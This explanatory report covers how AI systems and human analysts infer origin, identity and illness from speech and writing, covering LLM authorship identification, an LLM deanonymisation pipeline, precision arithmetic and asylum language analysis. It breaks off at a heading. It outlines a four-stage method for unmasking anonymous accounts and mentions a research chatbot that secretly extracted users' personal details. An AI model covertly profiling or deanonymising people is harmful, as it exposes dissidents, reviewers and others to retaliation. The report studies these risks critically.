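# AI inference of origin, identity and health from voice and writing, and its misuse

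## What voice and writing reveal, and how a guess is scored

People's speech and writing reveal facts about them that they have not stated. Pronunciation varies with region and social class, vocabulary varies with age and schooling, and some illnesses alter the voice. Parkinson's disease, for example, tends to make it quieter and flatter in pitch. People have always drawn conclusions from such signs, and some institutions do so formally. In language analysis, experts judge an asylum seeker's origin from recorded speech, and since 2017 Germany's Federal Office for Migration and Refugees (BAMF) has also used a dialect recognition program, DIAS. General-purpose language models can now make similar guesses about anyone from a recording or a few paragraphs of text.

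Judging origin from speech has a violent history. In the Book of Judges, the men of Gilead hold the crossings of the Jordan against fleeing Ephraimites, order each traveller to say "shibboleth", and kill those who say "sibboleth". Vigilantes around Tokyo used a similar test in September 1923, after the Great Kantō earthquake, when rumours spread that Koreans were setting fires and poisoning wells. They made strangers say *jūgoen gojissen* ("fifteen yen, fifty sen"), whose voiced consonants Korean speakers often pronounced as unvoiced, and killed people who mispronounced it. In the village of Fukuda, they killed nine Japanese travelling medicine sellers from Kagawa, on the island of Shikoku, because they mistook their dialect for Korean.

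### Origin, identity, illness

Software can pick up an accent even when it wasn't built to. *Mitigating Accent-Language Confusion in Self-Supervised Speech Representations for Language Identification* (2026) tested a program designed only to identify the language of a recording. On one collection of English spoken by Indians, the program labelled just 14% of the clips as English. Across this and two other collections, most of the wrong labels named the speaker's first language or one related to it or in contact with it. These labels were wrong about the language being spoken but were decent guesses at where the speakers came from. For example, the program labelled Hindi-accented English as Punjabi or Telugu, and Spanish-accented English as Catalan.

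The best-known recent case of identifying a writer from text is informal. In The Argument's *I can never talk to an AI anonymously again*, the journalist Kelsey Piper describes pasting 125 words of an unpublished column into Anthropic's language model Claude Opus 4.7 and asking who wrote them. The model named her, and did so again for a school progress report and a college application essay from fifteen years earlier. Rival models mostly named other writers. Semafor's *AI tools are making online anonymity increasingly difficult* (2026) reports that its writer Tom Chivers got the same result with a passage from his 2019 book, but this is weaker evidence because the book may have been in the model's training data. The ability also varied between versions. In *Claude doesn't know who you are*, a post on the forum LessWrong, a minor online writer whom Opus 4.7 had often named found that its successor,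 Opus 4.8, refused more often and never guessed correctly.

It is harder to show that AI can infer illness from a voice. *The Man Behind the Sound* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compiles recordings of patients with six diseases to test audio language models, which take in sound directly and not only a transcript. In one of its sources, the TORGO collection, people with cerebral palsy or motor neurone disease read words unrelated to their health, so the cue is their slurred articulation. A larger test gives little reason to think that general-purpose models can use such cues well. *HearSay Benchmark* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 audio language models on speakers' health, and the best was right 49.6% of the time, about the same as random guessing if the only choice were between ill and healthy.

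### What kind of guess, and from what kind of cue

*Attribute inference* means guessing a fact about a person that the person has not stated, such as age, illness or that they grew up in Punjab. *Identification* means working out which person produced a text or recording, such as who wrote a column. *A Survey of Large Audio Language Models* (2026) draws a similar distinction for sound, between leaks of identity and the inference of sensitive attributes. *Deanonymisation* is identification that links an anonymous or pseudonymous account to a real person. *Stylometry* is the measurement of writing style, which scholars have long used to attribute disputed texts.

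A model can guess a stranger's age, but it can name only people it has some record of. When Piper tried passages by friends who publish nothing under their real names, the model failed to identify them, though it sometimes named other members of the same circle. *Frontier models need only one text* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern on a large scale. Claude Fable 5.2, a later Anthropic model, named the reviewer of 55% of 15,000 anonymous conference reviews that had never been public. Its success rate was below 2% for authors whom a related model, Opus 5.5, rated as entirely unfamiliar.

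A combination of attributes can also identify a person. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) describe deanonymisation as profiling an unknown writer by collecting facts about them, then looking for a known person who matches all of those facts. They cite the computer scientist Latanya Sweeney's finding that postcode, birth date and gender together uniquely identify 87% of the US population.

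A second distinction is between content cues and style cues. A *content cue* is something a person says, such as a local street name, and a *style cue* is how they say it, including accent, rhythm and choice of words. Accent is the clearest style cue, since *Flexible and Interpretable Accent Distance Measurements* (2026) defines it as the elements of pronunciation that let a listener tell which region or class a speaker might be from. Reports of machine inference often blur the two kinds of cue. In *Beyond Memorization*, Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023) gave language models the comments of 520 Reddit users and asked for eight attributes, including location, age and income. The strongest model, OpenAI's GPT-4, got 85.5% right. In the paper's opening example, a commuter complains of waiting for a "hook turn", a traffic manoeuvre typical of Melbourne, and GPT-4 infers the city from that content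 cue. Most of the answers required less inference than this. The researchers graded how hard each attribute was to extract, and 872 of their 1,184 labels fell in the two easiest grades, where the user had either stated the fact ("I am 19 years old") or come close to it ("My wife and I are having our second child in April"). The 85.5% therefore mostly measures how well a model gathers what people have already disclosed, which is a real threat to privacy but a different one from inferring a person's origins from their syntax.

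Measuring what style alone contributes requires keeping content constant. Tsaprazlis, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *SPARC*, did this with podcast transcripts. They gave software two passages and asked whether the same person had spoken both, then repeated the test with passages from within a single episode, so that a shared topic could no longer reveal the answer. They scored each system by its equal error rate, the point at which it wrongly accepts and wrongly rejects equally often; 50% is pure guessing. SentenceBERT, an older text-comparison method, went from 35% to 46%, which means it had mostly been matching topics. *Explainable Disentangled Representation Learning for Generalizable Authorship Attribution* (2026) calls this the content-confound problem. Two large language models did better on the within-episode test, at 32% and 34.5%. Wording therefore carries some information about the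 speaker even without the sound, but a system that errs on a third of pairs is far from able to identify anyone.

The HearSay test took the opposite approach and removed the sound. Accuracy fell sharply when models received transcripts instead of recordings, and Wang and colleagues conclude that the voice itself had revealed the speakers' traits. It is believable that sound helped, but the transcript scores fell *below* random guessing, which a lack of information alone cannot explain. Models that declined to answer or kept returning the same category would produce such scores, so the comparison probably overstates how much of the accuracy came from sound.

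### How a model arrives at a guess

Software first has to turn speech or text into numbers. For speech, it slides a short window along the recording and measures the sound at each position. If the recording has T samples and the window covers W samples and moves forward H samples at a time, this gives (T − W)/H + 1 measurements, rounded down. One second of sound at 16,000 samples per second, with the common settings of W = 400 and H = 160, gives 98 measurements. A neural network then converts the measurements into vectors, which are long lists of numbers that reflect each sound and the sounds around it.

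The next step depends on the task. In the usual design, as *AccentCL* (2026) describes it, an accent classifier pools the vectors of a whole utterance into one and passes that to a final layer trained on recordings with known accents. This layer gives a score to each accent on a fixed list. One widely used classifier lists 16 accents, and a speaker whose accent is not on the list is still assigned one of them. A speaker recognition program instead reduces each recording to a *voiceprint*, a numerical summary from which it can recognise the speaker, and treats two voiceprints that lie close together as probably the same person. The distance between voiceprints need not match how similar the voices sound to people. In *Do speech foundation models perceive speaker similarity as humans do?*, Kishi, Yagi and colleagues (2026) compared more than 40 models with human listeners to see how far the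 two agree.

Such a program does not always learn the patterns its makers intended. Bafna and Wiesner (2025), in *LID Models are Actually Accent Classifiers*, shuffled short stretches of speech and found that language-identification software still gave much the same answers. The software evidently relied on brief sound sequences, which survive shuffling and carry over from a speaker's first language, and hardly used words or grammar. This explains why the Hindi speakers' English was identified as Punjabi.

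Older stylometry counts function words and short letter sequences in a text and compares the counts with those of known authors. Large language models need no special training for this task. They learn to predict the next word from large amounts of general text, and a user can ask them in ordinary language where a writer lives or what the writer's name is. An audio language model works the same way, with the recording converted to vectors and placed before the question. A model will also explain its guess if asked, but the explanation deserves little trust. Piper found the explanations "often absolute nonsense" even when the name was right. One relied on the claim that effective altruists, members of a philanthropic movement, are fond of a 1942 film comedy.

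### Three meanings of "better than humans"

Claims that machines outdo people at this can mean three things, which call for different evidence.

Most literally, outperforming people means being more accurate on the same material. To show this, a researcher must give people and machines identical texts or recordings and check both against independently established facts. Staab and colleagues could not do that, because they had worked out the "true" answers themselves from the comments, with the help of search engines and the names of the forums, which the models did not see. A model scored against such answers can match people but hardly beat them. However, GPT-4 inferred from the text alone many of the 51 labels that the researchers could settle only by looking at the forum name, which hints that it may be more accurate than people on the same text.

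Their evidence is much stronger for the claim that machines are cheaper and faster at similar accuracy. Two people spent a week and a total of 112 hours labelling the profiles, at a notional cost of about $2,250. GPT-4 processed them in 27.5 minutes for about $20. Lermen and colleagues also argue that the change is in cost rather than capability, since their system costs $1 to $4 a profile and relies on the same signals that a skilled investigator would notice.

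The remaining meaning is reach, the ability to do to millions of people what an investigator does to one. The test here is how well a system performs as the number of candidates grows. Lermen and colleagues matched LinkedIn profiles to accounts on the technology forum Hacker News. With the threshold set so that nine in ten of its answers were right, their system found 68% of the true matches among 1,000 candidates and 55% among 89,000. Reach also affects accuracy by changing who is examined. A detective usually has some reason to suspect a person, but when a program runs on everybody, most of the people it checks will not have the attribute, which greatly lowers the share of its positive answers that are right.

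### Scoring a guess

Suppose a phone company wants to find customers who grew up on a particular island. It runs a program on recordings of 10,000 callers, 100 of whom grew up there. The program flags 90 of those 100 callers and 990 of the other 9,900.

| Measure | Meaning | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | How common the attribute is among the people tested | 100 of 10,000 = 1% |
| Sensitivity, or recall | Share of true cases that the test flags | 90 of 100 = 90% |
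| Specificity | Share of non-cases that it correctly leaves unflagged | 8,910 of 9,900 = 90% |
| Precision | Share of its positive answers that are right | 90 of 1,080 = 8.3% |
| Likelihood ratio | How much more probable the evidence (here, a flag) is under one hypothesis than under its rival | 90% ÷ 10% = 9 |

Anyone who reads "90% sensitivity, 90% specificity" is likely to assume that a flagged caller is probably an islander. Eleven times out of twelve the caller is not. The general formula for the share of flagged people who truly have the attribute is:

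**precision = (sensitivity × base rate) ÷ [sensitivity × base rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate)]**

With the figures above, this is 0.009 ÷ (0.009 + 0.099), or 8.3%. If half the callers had grown up on the island, the program would, with the same error rates, be right about 90% of the people it flagged. An official or employer can therefore learn very little from a precision figure measured in one population about the program's precision in another where the attribute is rarer.

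The likelihood ratio separates the strength of the evidence from the starting odds. Before the test, the odds that a caller is an islander are 1 to 99. A flag multiplies those odds by the likelihood ratio, 9, which gives 9 to 99, again a probability of 8.3%. An expert witness can in principle report the ratio and leave the starting odds to the court.

The same arithmetic applies to identification. In most of the tests by Lermen and colleagues, every account had a true match among the candidates, a base rate of 100%. They argue that the rate of wrong guesses should carry over to the open internet, which is plausible, but precision would not, because, as they note, any guess is probably false when a match is unlikely to exist. Average scores can also mislead. Tsaprazlis and colleagues compared two language models with nearly identical averages. At a threshold strict enough to wrongly accept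 only 1% of pairs, one model accepted more than twice as many of the true matches as the other. Strict thresholds are what matter when searching a large crowd for one person.

### Four views of the danger

People disagree about more than the error rates of such guesses. Some think that the guesses are mostly right, and that people are losing the ability to keep their origins, illnesses or authorship private. Others think that the guesses are often wrong and that those in authority believe them anyway, as the villagers of Fukuda believed what they thought they heard. Others, including many of the institutions that use the methods, consider a guess useful as one indication among several, provided that nobody decides on it alone. Some hold that inferring what a person has chosen not to say is wrong even when the answer is correct.

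## The view that the inferences are accurate and expose people

Most researchers who believe these inferences are accurate, and therefore dangerous, work on privacy and computer security. They argue that an anonymous account often contains enough clues for a patient investigator to work out who runs it, but that investigators are too expensive to use on more than a very few people. Lermen and colleagues call this protection "practical obscurity" and argue that language models have removed it, because a model can do the reading for a few dollars.

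Computer scientists have long known that a few details can identify someone in anonymous data. Narayanan and Shmatikov took film ratings that Netflix had released without customers' names and matched them to public profiles on IMDb. A handful of films was enough to identify a person. A later study found that four places and times single out 95% of the people in a set of mobile phone records. Both attacks needed structured data. Forum posts are free text, so identifying the writer involves noticing that a complaint about a particular bridge reveals a city, or that a remark about a merger reveals an employer. Before language models could do this, people had to do it themselves, which took hours.

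If this view is right, the people who lose most are those nobody would otherwise have bothered to investigate. In The Argument, Piper gives the example of someone who leaves a job and posts a detailed anonymous review of the company on Glassdoor. She expects employers to be able to identify such reviewers within a year or two. Lermen and colleagues worry about governments that want to unmask dissidents, and about fraudsters who want to know more about their targets. These uses only require guesses that are cheap and usually right, but the evidence that they are usually right is uneven.

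### What Reddit comments give away

Staab and colleagues made the case first, in 2023, with a test on 520 Reddit users. They imagined someone who copies a whole forum, puts each user's comments into a standard prompt, and asks a language model for the user's sex, age, location, place of birth, relationship status, education, occupation and income. They tried nine models. GPT-4 was right 85.5% of the time overall, with accuracy ranging from 97.8% for sex and 92.7% for place of birth down to 62.5% for income. When it could offer three guesses for each attribute, one of them was right 95.2% of the time. Bigger models did better. The smallest version of Meta's Llama 2 got 51% right and the largest 66%.

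The argument from cost depends more on the price of profiling than on its accuracy. The human labellers cost about $4.30 a profile and GPT-4 cost 4 cents. At 4 cents, a snooper can profile everyone instead of choosing targets.

The score needs more careful reading because it measures agreement with the researchers' own labels. They rated their certainty in each label from one to five, and scored the models on the 1,066 labels (out of 1,184) that they had rated three or higher. GPT-4 lost a point whenever it disagreed with one of these labels, even if the labeller had made the mistake. If the labeller and the model both took a user for a man because of the user's hobbies, the model gained a point even if they were wrong. Staab and colleagues mostly claim "near-human performance", the most that such a test can show, but they also write that models sometimes surpass the labellers.

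The score also covers only 1,184 of a possible 4,160 facts (eight attributes for each of 520 users). The labellers could not settle the rest, even though they had picked forums where people tend to talk about themselves. The study does not score guesses about those remaining facts, so it does not measure how often a model makes something up when the comments contain no good clue. The low number of settled facts also suggests that most of the users had kept most of the eight facts to themselves, at least as far as a human reader could tell.

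In the same paper, Staab and colleagues ran the comments through a commercial tool that masks place names, ages, dates and organisations. GPT-4 still got the location right about 55% of the time, down from 86%, so it must have been using more than explicit mentions. The researchers also built a chatbot that made friendly conversation while secretly trying to find out its user's age, sex and home town, and it guessed correctly 59% of the time. That figure deserves little weight, because GPT-4 also played the users, 20 invented people instructed not to reveal those facts.

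Later systems have automated more of the work. Du and colleagues (2025) built AutoProfiler, which uses four language-model agents working together to extract sensitive attributes from a pseudonymous account. According to Lermen and colleagues, it got 85% to 92% of the attributes right. But in Du and colleagues' study, people still matched the profiles to names by searching LinkedIn by hand.

### From a profile to a name

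Lermen and colleagues automated that step too. In their simplest experiment, a model summarised a person's posts, leaving out names, account handles and links, and a language model with web search tried to identify the person from the summary. They tested this on 338 Hacker News users whose public profiles linked to their LinkedIn pages, so they knew the right answers. The searching model named 226 users (67%) correctly, named the wrong person for 25, and gave no answer for nearly all the others, so 90% of the names it gave were right. Each profile cost $1 to $4, for a total of at most about $1,350. In two smaller groups of Reddit users, it identified between 25% and 52%, and 72% to 90% of the names it gave were right.

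Lermen and colleagues also tested the system on interviews that Anthropic had published after removing some details to hide the participants' identities. The full set covered 125 scientists and their use of AI. Of the 33 who had talked about their past research, the system named 9 correctly and 2 wrongly, and it refused or gave up on the other 22. An earlier attempt by another researcher, Li, had identified 6 of 24. Lermen and colleagues had no answer key and checked the matches by hand, so the count of 9 depends on their judgement. Still, more than a quarter of the scientists tested seem to have been identifiable from a conversation about their work.

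Web search makes it hard to see why an attack succeeds, since the search engine may be doing much of the work. So the researchers also built a system that looks for people in a fixed set of candidates, the one that matched LinkedIn profiles to Hacker News accounts. In its main test, it had 987 people to find among about 89,000 accounts. It has four stages:

1. *Extract.* A language model reads a user's posts and condenses them into a short biography.
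2. *Search.* The system turns each biography into a vector and retrieves the 100 candidates whose vectors lie closest to the target's.
3. *Reason.* A cheap model picks the most likely of the 100, or none. A stronger model then compares that candidate with the target in detail.
4. *Calibrate.* The stronger model states how confident it is, and the system stays silent below a chosen threshold. A higher threshold means fewer answers and fewer mistakes.

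For comparison, the researchers adapted the Netflix attack to a list of attributes such as employers, cities and programming languages.

| Method | True matches found at 90% precision | True matches found at 99% precision |
|---|---|---|
| Adapted Netflix attack | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Extract and search only | 26.3% | 4.4% |
| All four stages | 54.2% | 45.1% |

The search stage finds people who resemble the target, and many people in a pool of 89,000 technology enthusiasts do. Telling them apart requires something closer to reading, so most of the gain at the strict threshold comes from the reasoning stage.

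The system matched far fewer people when the researchers gave it less information. They took 9,781 Reddit users who had posted in both the main film forum and smaller ones, treated each user's two sets of posts as if they came from different people, and kept only the opinions of films. At 99% precision, the system matched the two sets for 2.8% of users. Nearly half of the users had mentioned only one film in both sets. At 90% precision, the system matched 3.1% of users with one film in common and 48.1% of those with ten or more. In practice, someone trying to identify people would use more than film opinions, so 2.8% is too low as a general estimate, but the test shows that exposure depends strongly on how much a person has posted.

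Lermen and colleagues acknowledge the main weakness of these tests. To check an answer, they need people whose identity they already know, and people who link their accounts to their LinkedIn pages probably never cared much about anonymity. Splitting one person's posts in two instead works for anyone, but the two halves are more alike than a person's public and secret accounts would be. For both reasons, the tests are likely to find a larger share of people than real use would.

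To see what happens when the person may not be among the candidates at all, the researchers split the posts of another group of Reddit users by date and added 5,000 users who had no match to find. Their formula for precision extends the general one with a term for people whom the system matches to the wrong account:

**precision = (π × TPR) ÷ [π × TPR + π × FMR + (1 − π) × FPIR]**

Here π is the base rate (the share of targets who have a match among the candidates) and TPR is the recall. FMR is the share of targets with a match whom the system links to the wrong person, and FPIR is the share of targets *without* a match for whom it names somebody anyway. Lermen and colleagues calculate that even if only one target in 10,000 has a match, a version of the system without the final ranking stage could find about 9% of the matches at 90% precision.

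This last result is less certain than it looks. When matches are that rare, 90% precision requires the system to wrongly name someone for no more than about one in a million of the targets who have no match. A sample of 5,000 is too small to measure that rate. The system must have made no such mistakes in the sample, but that would also be quite likely if the true rate were, say, 1 in 10,000, which would put precision at about 8%. The researchers note that their estimates vary a lot when matches are rare. Their evidence is good that a snooper can find someone who is probably on a given list, but much weaker that a snooper can search a whole platform for someone who is unlikely to be there.

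### Naming a writer from one passage

Lermen and colleagues' system works mainly from content, so it can extract little about people who never mention their job, town or tastes. Piper's experiment was alarming because it suggested that such caution might not help. The Argument reports that Claude Opus 4.7 identified her from writing in genres she had never published in, including a film review and a fantasy novel, though the novel took about 500 words. She had switched off the model's memory, and a friend got the same result for the column on his own computer, so the model was not just taking her name from her account.

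Other writers soon tried it. FlowingData's *writing style as your digital fingerprint* (2026) quotes the Washington Post columnist Megan McArdle, whom Claude named from 1,132 words of an unpublished science fiction novel and from passages of her eulogy for her mother. In *A case study on truesight capabilities of Claude Opus 4.7*, Järviniemi reports that when given messages to friends that he had translated from Finnish, the model named him in about half of its attempts. ("Truesight" is internet slang for recognising a writer from text alone.) Others had more mixed results. One blogger got the right answer for three short unpublished passages but not for any of four application essays from 2003, and another found that the model succeeded only on his usual subjects.

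Several people confirmed that Opus 4.8 did worse, though at least one writer still got a correct guess from an unpublished post. Anthropic may have trained the model to decline, or the model may have become worse at the task, perhaps as a side effect of another change. Users cannot tell which happened. If the model still has the ability but declines to use it, the refusals protect people less than they seem to.

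These stories have obvious problems as evidence. The writers are nearly all prolific and well known, at least within their circles. People whom the model fails to recognise have less reason to write about it, so nobody knows how many failures there were. Without a fixed list of candidates, it is also hard to say how surprising a correct answer is. When rival models misidentified Piper, they tended to name other popular bloggers. If a model draws its guesses from a small set of such names, it will sometimes identify one of those writers correctly by chance.

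A reader of The Argument raised a more specific version of this worry, suggesting that a model might name Piper whenever it is asked to guess an author, because she is known for giving models that task. That would fit her finding that the model attributed a friend's messages to her, but it does not explain why the model also identified so many other people.

It is also doubtful that style alone identified these writers. Translation from Finnish removes most of what is distinctive about someone's phrasing, and Järviniemi's messages were about testing language models on lists of Finns, which leaves far fewer likely authors. Piper concedes that the topic of her college essay, competitive debating, may have given the model a similar hint. *Truesight*, a LessWrong post, proposes a better test with a fixed set of candidates, altered versions of each text to show which cues the model relies on,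 and private texts that the model cannot have memorised.

### Controlled tests

Desai and colleagues have since done much of this. They collected 18,677 texts that were either private or too recent for the models to have seen in training. They gave each model one text at a time and asked who wrote it, without providing web access or a list of names. Besides the 55% of conference reviews, Fable 5.2 named the account behind 31% of 1,258 Reddit comments and the author of 32% of 206 stories. Across thousands of texts, it named different people for different texts, so Piper's fame for playing this game cannot explain the results.

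The conference reviews are the most convincing part. Their authors really were writing anonymously, and the researchers did not pick them for being careless about it. They were, however, academics with published work in the same field. The other texts show how steeply Fable 5.2's success rises with the size of a writer's public record:

| Writer | Share of texts for which Fable 5.2 named the writer |
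|---|---|
| Reddit user with no activity in that forum over a year | 2% |
| Reddit user with 1 to 50 posts and comments | 13% |
| Reddit user with more than 500 | 69% |
| Story author with no page on the book site Goodreads | 4% |
| Story author with 1,000 to 10,000 ratings there | 50% |
| Story author with more than 10,000 ratings | 100% |

The bottom row covers only 34 stories, but the pattern holds in every group. People with a small public record are fairly safe for now, but they are becoming less so. Opus 5.5 named the account behind 17% of the Reddit comments, barely half the share named by Fable 5.2, which came out less than two months later. More time to think also helped Fable 5.2 name accounts it rated only a little familiar. Its success rate on these rose from 8% at the lowest effort setting to 38% at the highest, although there were only 19 such accounts.

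A snooper can also use a model that is sometimes wrong, provided its stated confidence is a good guide to which answers are right. Fable 5.2 gave a confidence of 25% or more for a quarter of its answers on the public texts, and 87% of those answers were correct. Average scores alone therefore understate the risk to privacy. But the 87% comes from a sample full of academics, published authors and active Reddit users. The model would name fewer ordinary people correctly from their texts, and its confident answers might well be wrong more often.

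Desai and colleagues also tested what gives people away. The topic alone was rarely enough. Opus 5.5 guessed the reviewer 2% of the time when it saw only the title and abstract of the paper under review, compared with 28% when it read the review. Part of that difference comes from the review's content, since Fable 5.2 named 80% of the reviewers who cited their own work and 17% of those who did not. Wording matters too. After another model rewrote a set of private reviews to disguise their style, Opus 5.5's success rate fell from 41% to about 16%. The same rewriting made little difference for research papers, whose authors it named 31% of the time instead of 35%. Style and content evidently both contribute, in proportions that depend on the kind of text, and nobody has shown that models can routinely name people from style alone.

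A list of candidates makes it easier to identify a writer. The conference had published the names of 3,672 of its reviewers. With that list, Fable 5.2's success rate on a sample of 2,000 reviews rose from 55% to 76%. The highest possible score was 84%, because some reviewers had kept their names off the list. Many real cases also involve a known group of candidates. An employer who wants to know which member of staff wrote a complaint already has a list of staff, and may have years of their emails too.

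That last point matters for people who publish nothing, because somebody else may still hold a large collection of their writing. *Can Prompt Anonymity Protect Your Identity From LLM Providers?* (Pham, Sheils and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an AI company could recognise users who send their questions through a service that hides who they are, by comparing their anonymous conversations with earlier ones on file. The system could match at least one conversation for 50% to 75% of the people who used AI for programming, but for at most about 10% of general users. At the threshold used, it would also wrongly claim to recognise 10% of people who were not on file, which is a high rate of false alarms. The programming figure rests on only about 30 people, who may have been easy to recognise because they kept returning to the same projects.

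## The view that speech is a poor guide to origin

Researchers can test a system that identifies writers because they know who wrote each text. Asylum officials seldom have a known answer against which to check a judgment of where someone comes from. They have nonetheless used language analysis for more than thirty years, and many linguists have long objected that speech cannot settle a person's origin. These linguists fear that officials will believe a wrong guess, and that a Syrian refugee, for example, will lose protection because an analyst reported that they sound Iraqi.

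### How language analysis works

Sweden's immigration authority began testing asylum seekers' speech in 1993, when claims were rising across Europe and politicians suspected that many were false. Wilson (2016), in *Language Analysis for the Determination of Origin (LADO)*, traces how the practice spread. The authority's testing unit became a company, Eqvator, which carried out around 2,500 tests a year and offered its services to six other countries. The Dutch Immigration and Naturalisation Service (IND) set up its own bureau in 1999. According to Matras (2018), in *Duly verified*, Britain buys reports from two other Swedish firms, Sprakab and Verified, and ordered 4,760 between 2014 and 2017. Manzotti, in *A European language detection software to determine asylum seekers' country of origin*, cites a 2022 count of seven EU countries and Switzerland that had used the practice for years. The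 Home Office's *Language analysis* (2025) still instructs British officials on when to ask for it.

Authorities ask for a language analysis when they doubt an applicant's story. The applicant may speak the expected language badly or with an unexpected accent, know little about the supposed home region, or hold documents that look unreliable. Usually the analyst has to say whether a stated origin is true, which specialists call verification. Working out an unknown origin, called classification, is harder because there are many possible answers.

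Matras, a linguist who has written reports for asylum seekers' lawyers, describes Verified's procedure. The applicant talks by phone or Skype, usually for a little over 20 minutes, to an interviewer who asks about their home town, house, family, work, food and festivals. (In the Netherlands, an IND caseworker conducts the interview with an interpreter present.) Native speakers of the language, whom Verified calls analysts, then pick out forms that vary by region. In Arabic, for example, they note whether the speaker pronounces the consonant *q* as a *q*, a *g* or a catch in the throat. A typical report covers five or six features of pronunciation, about the same number of features of word endings, a few of sentence structure and perhaps two or three words.

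A supervisor, whom Verified calls the linguist, writes the report and rates the speech on a seven-point scale, from high certainty that it fits the community the applicant claims to high certainty that it does not. The Home Office gets a preliminary answer within half an hour of the interview and the full report within three to five working days. Officials are supposed to weigh the report alongside the asylum interview and any documents, and never to decide on the report alone. An applicant who loses can appeal and commission a second report from a counter-expert, who usually works from the same recording.

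### Why dialect is not nationality

In June 2004, nineteen linguists published the Language and National Origin Group's *Guidelines for the Use of Language Analysis*. Their central argument is that nationality is a political and bureaucratic status with no necessary connection to language. Speech can sometimes show where a person was *socialised*, meaning where they learned to be a member of a local society. For most people this is also their country of origin, but not for a child whose parents fled across a border. For example, an Afghan citizen who grew up in Pakistan may sound like the neighbours there.

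Speech sometimes cannot show even which country a person was socialised in, because languages cross borders. The Guidelines give the examples of ethnic Armenians, who speak the same standard variety in Armenia and Azerbaijan, and Hazaras, who speak Hazaragi in both Afghanistan and Pakistan. In such cases, the linguists say the analyst should name in advance the features that reliably distinguish speakers from the two countries, and find a way to elicit them without distorting the person's speech. If no such features exist, or none appear in the recording, the analyst should report that the country cannot be determined from language.

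Many people also grow up with two or more language varieties at home and switch between them in one conversation, often without noticing. An interviewer who asks a Sierra Leonean to speak only Krio, the country's creole, may be asking for the impossible, since even linguists struggle to separate Krio from Sierra Leonean English. Speech changes over time too, and some interviews take place years after the person left home.

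The interview itself can change how a person speaks. Speakers of a local dialect tend to shift towards the standard language when an interpreter uses it, whether or not they mean to. An analyst may then mistake standard forms, or clumsy attempts at them, for signs of another origin. The Guidelines add that linguists do not know how far people can consciously control which variety they use, so an odd mixture of varieties and a convincing accent are both weak evidence of whether a speaker is honest.

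The Guidelines also tell linguists to express their certainty with words such as "likely" and never with percentages, because the method does not produce such statistics. This practice is honest, but it makes the conclusions hard to check. Unless someone has counted how often the "likely" verdicts turn out right, a court cannot know whether the word means 60% or 95%.

### A speaker from the border

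One of Matras's cases combines these problems. A speaker of Kurmanji, a variety of Kurdish, said that his family had moved from Derik, a Syrian town on the Iraqi border, to Qamishli, further west on the Turkish border. Verified compared his speech with the Kurmanji of Qamishli and with the south-eastern Kurmanji of northern Iraq and a neighbouring part of Turkey. It found features that belong to Derik. The dialect across the border shares these features, so Verified counted them as south-eastern and concluded that he probably did not belong to the Qamishli community. The Home Office takes a finding of south-eastern Kurmanji to mean Iraqi origin.

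The comparison left out the history the man had given. Someone from a Derik family who lived in Qamishli should have some features of Derik speech, so those features do not count against his story. To distinguish him from an Iraqi, an analyst needs a feature that differs between Derik and the Iraqi side of the border.

Such features are harder to find than Verified's reports suggest. In all its Kurmanji reports, Verified checks whether the speaker simplifies the cluster *xw* to *x*, which it treats as a south-eastern trait. Matras looked up the word for "food" in a database of Kurdish dialects that he had built with colleagues. Speakers said *xarin*, with the simple *x*, in two of five places in Iraq and four of eight in Syria. On those figures the likelihood ratio for Iraq over Syria is 0.4 ÷ 0.5, or 0.8, so hearing *xarin* would count very slightly in favour of Syria. With only one recording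 from each place, it is safer to conclude that the word is no evidence of which country the speaker comes from. If every feature in a recording is like this, the likelihood ratio stays close to 1 and the analysis gives the official almost no help in deciding where the speaker is from.

### Linguists and native speakers

The Guidelines reserve the work for qualified linguists with up-to-date knowledge of the language. The linguists argue that native speakers without that training do not qualify, just as a good tennis player may be unable to explain which muscles produce the stroke. But the IND, Sprakab and Verified all employ native speakers without linguistics degrees, train them, and have a linguist supervise them. They say that someone who grew up with a language hears things that no published description records. Few linguists are native speakers of Somali or Pashto, so an agency often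 has to choose between linguistic training and native knowledge or combine them in a team.

Wilson tested the question in a 2009 experiment and published revised results with the phonetician Paul Foulkes in 2011. They played seven voices speaking English, five from Ghana and two from Nigeria, to 42 listeners and asked whether each speaker was Ghanaian. The listeners fell into four groups: Ghanaians with no training in linguistics, British linguistics undergraduates, academic phoneticians, and professional language analysts. Every group except the Ghanaians received a three-page guide to Ghanaian pronunciation.

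The untrained Ghanaians did best, with 86% of their answers correct. The phoneticians got 81% right when "unsure" answers were left out, which was not significantly different. The undergraduates scored 68% and the professional analysts 55%. A listener who called every voice Ghanaian would have scored 71%. Confidence did not predict accuracy in any group, which is a problem for a procedure that reports its conclusions as degrees of certainty.

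The professionals' result is less damning than it looks, because they heard short clips in varieties they did not specialise in and could not consult a native speaker, as some of them normally would. The groups were also small, at about ten people on average, and two Nigerian voices are too few to show how well anyone detects Nigerians. A more useful finding is that the groups misjudged different voices. One sample misled 44% of the Ghanaians and 10% of the phoneticians, while another misled 11% and 40% respectively. They were probably listening for different things, which is a reason to have them work together.

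Gombe (2021), in *A Comparative Phonological Analysis of Varieties of English Spoken by Native Speakers*, ran a larger test on the English of people whose first language was Hausa, Igbo, Kanuri or Yoruba. The listeners were 80 Nigerians without linguistic training, 25 Nigerian linguists and 13 UK-based phoneticians, who worked from descriptions of the four accents. They heard four voices for each accent and two from outside Nigeria. The table shows how often listeners recognised each accent. The figures for Nigerian listeners cover only those who had the accent themselves.

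| Accent | Nigerians without training | Nigerian linguists | UK phoneticians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hausa | 81% | 88% | 56% |
| Igbo | 78% | 92% | 33% |
| Kanuri | 76% | 35% | 50% |
| Yoruba | 71% | 75% | 87% |

Native speakers were significantly better than others at recognising their own accent, and linguistic training made no overall difference to them (76% against 77%). However, the phoneticians beat Yoruba speakers on Yoruba English, probably because its speakers have an obvious habit of dropping *h* where standard English has it and inserting it where it does not. The Kanuri linguists did very badly, but there were only five of them.

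For asylum decisions, the errors are more worrying than the ranking. Untrained listeners wrongly rejected roughly a quarter of the speakers who shared their accent. An asylum office wants to tell nationals from non-nationals, but the groups all did this poorly, correctly rejecting the two non-Nigerian voices only 21% to 32% of the time. Two voices are too few for a firm figure, however, and an analyst has more to work with in a 20-minute interview than in a clip.

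### Eight cases with a known answer

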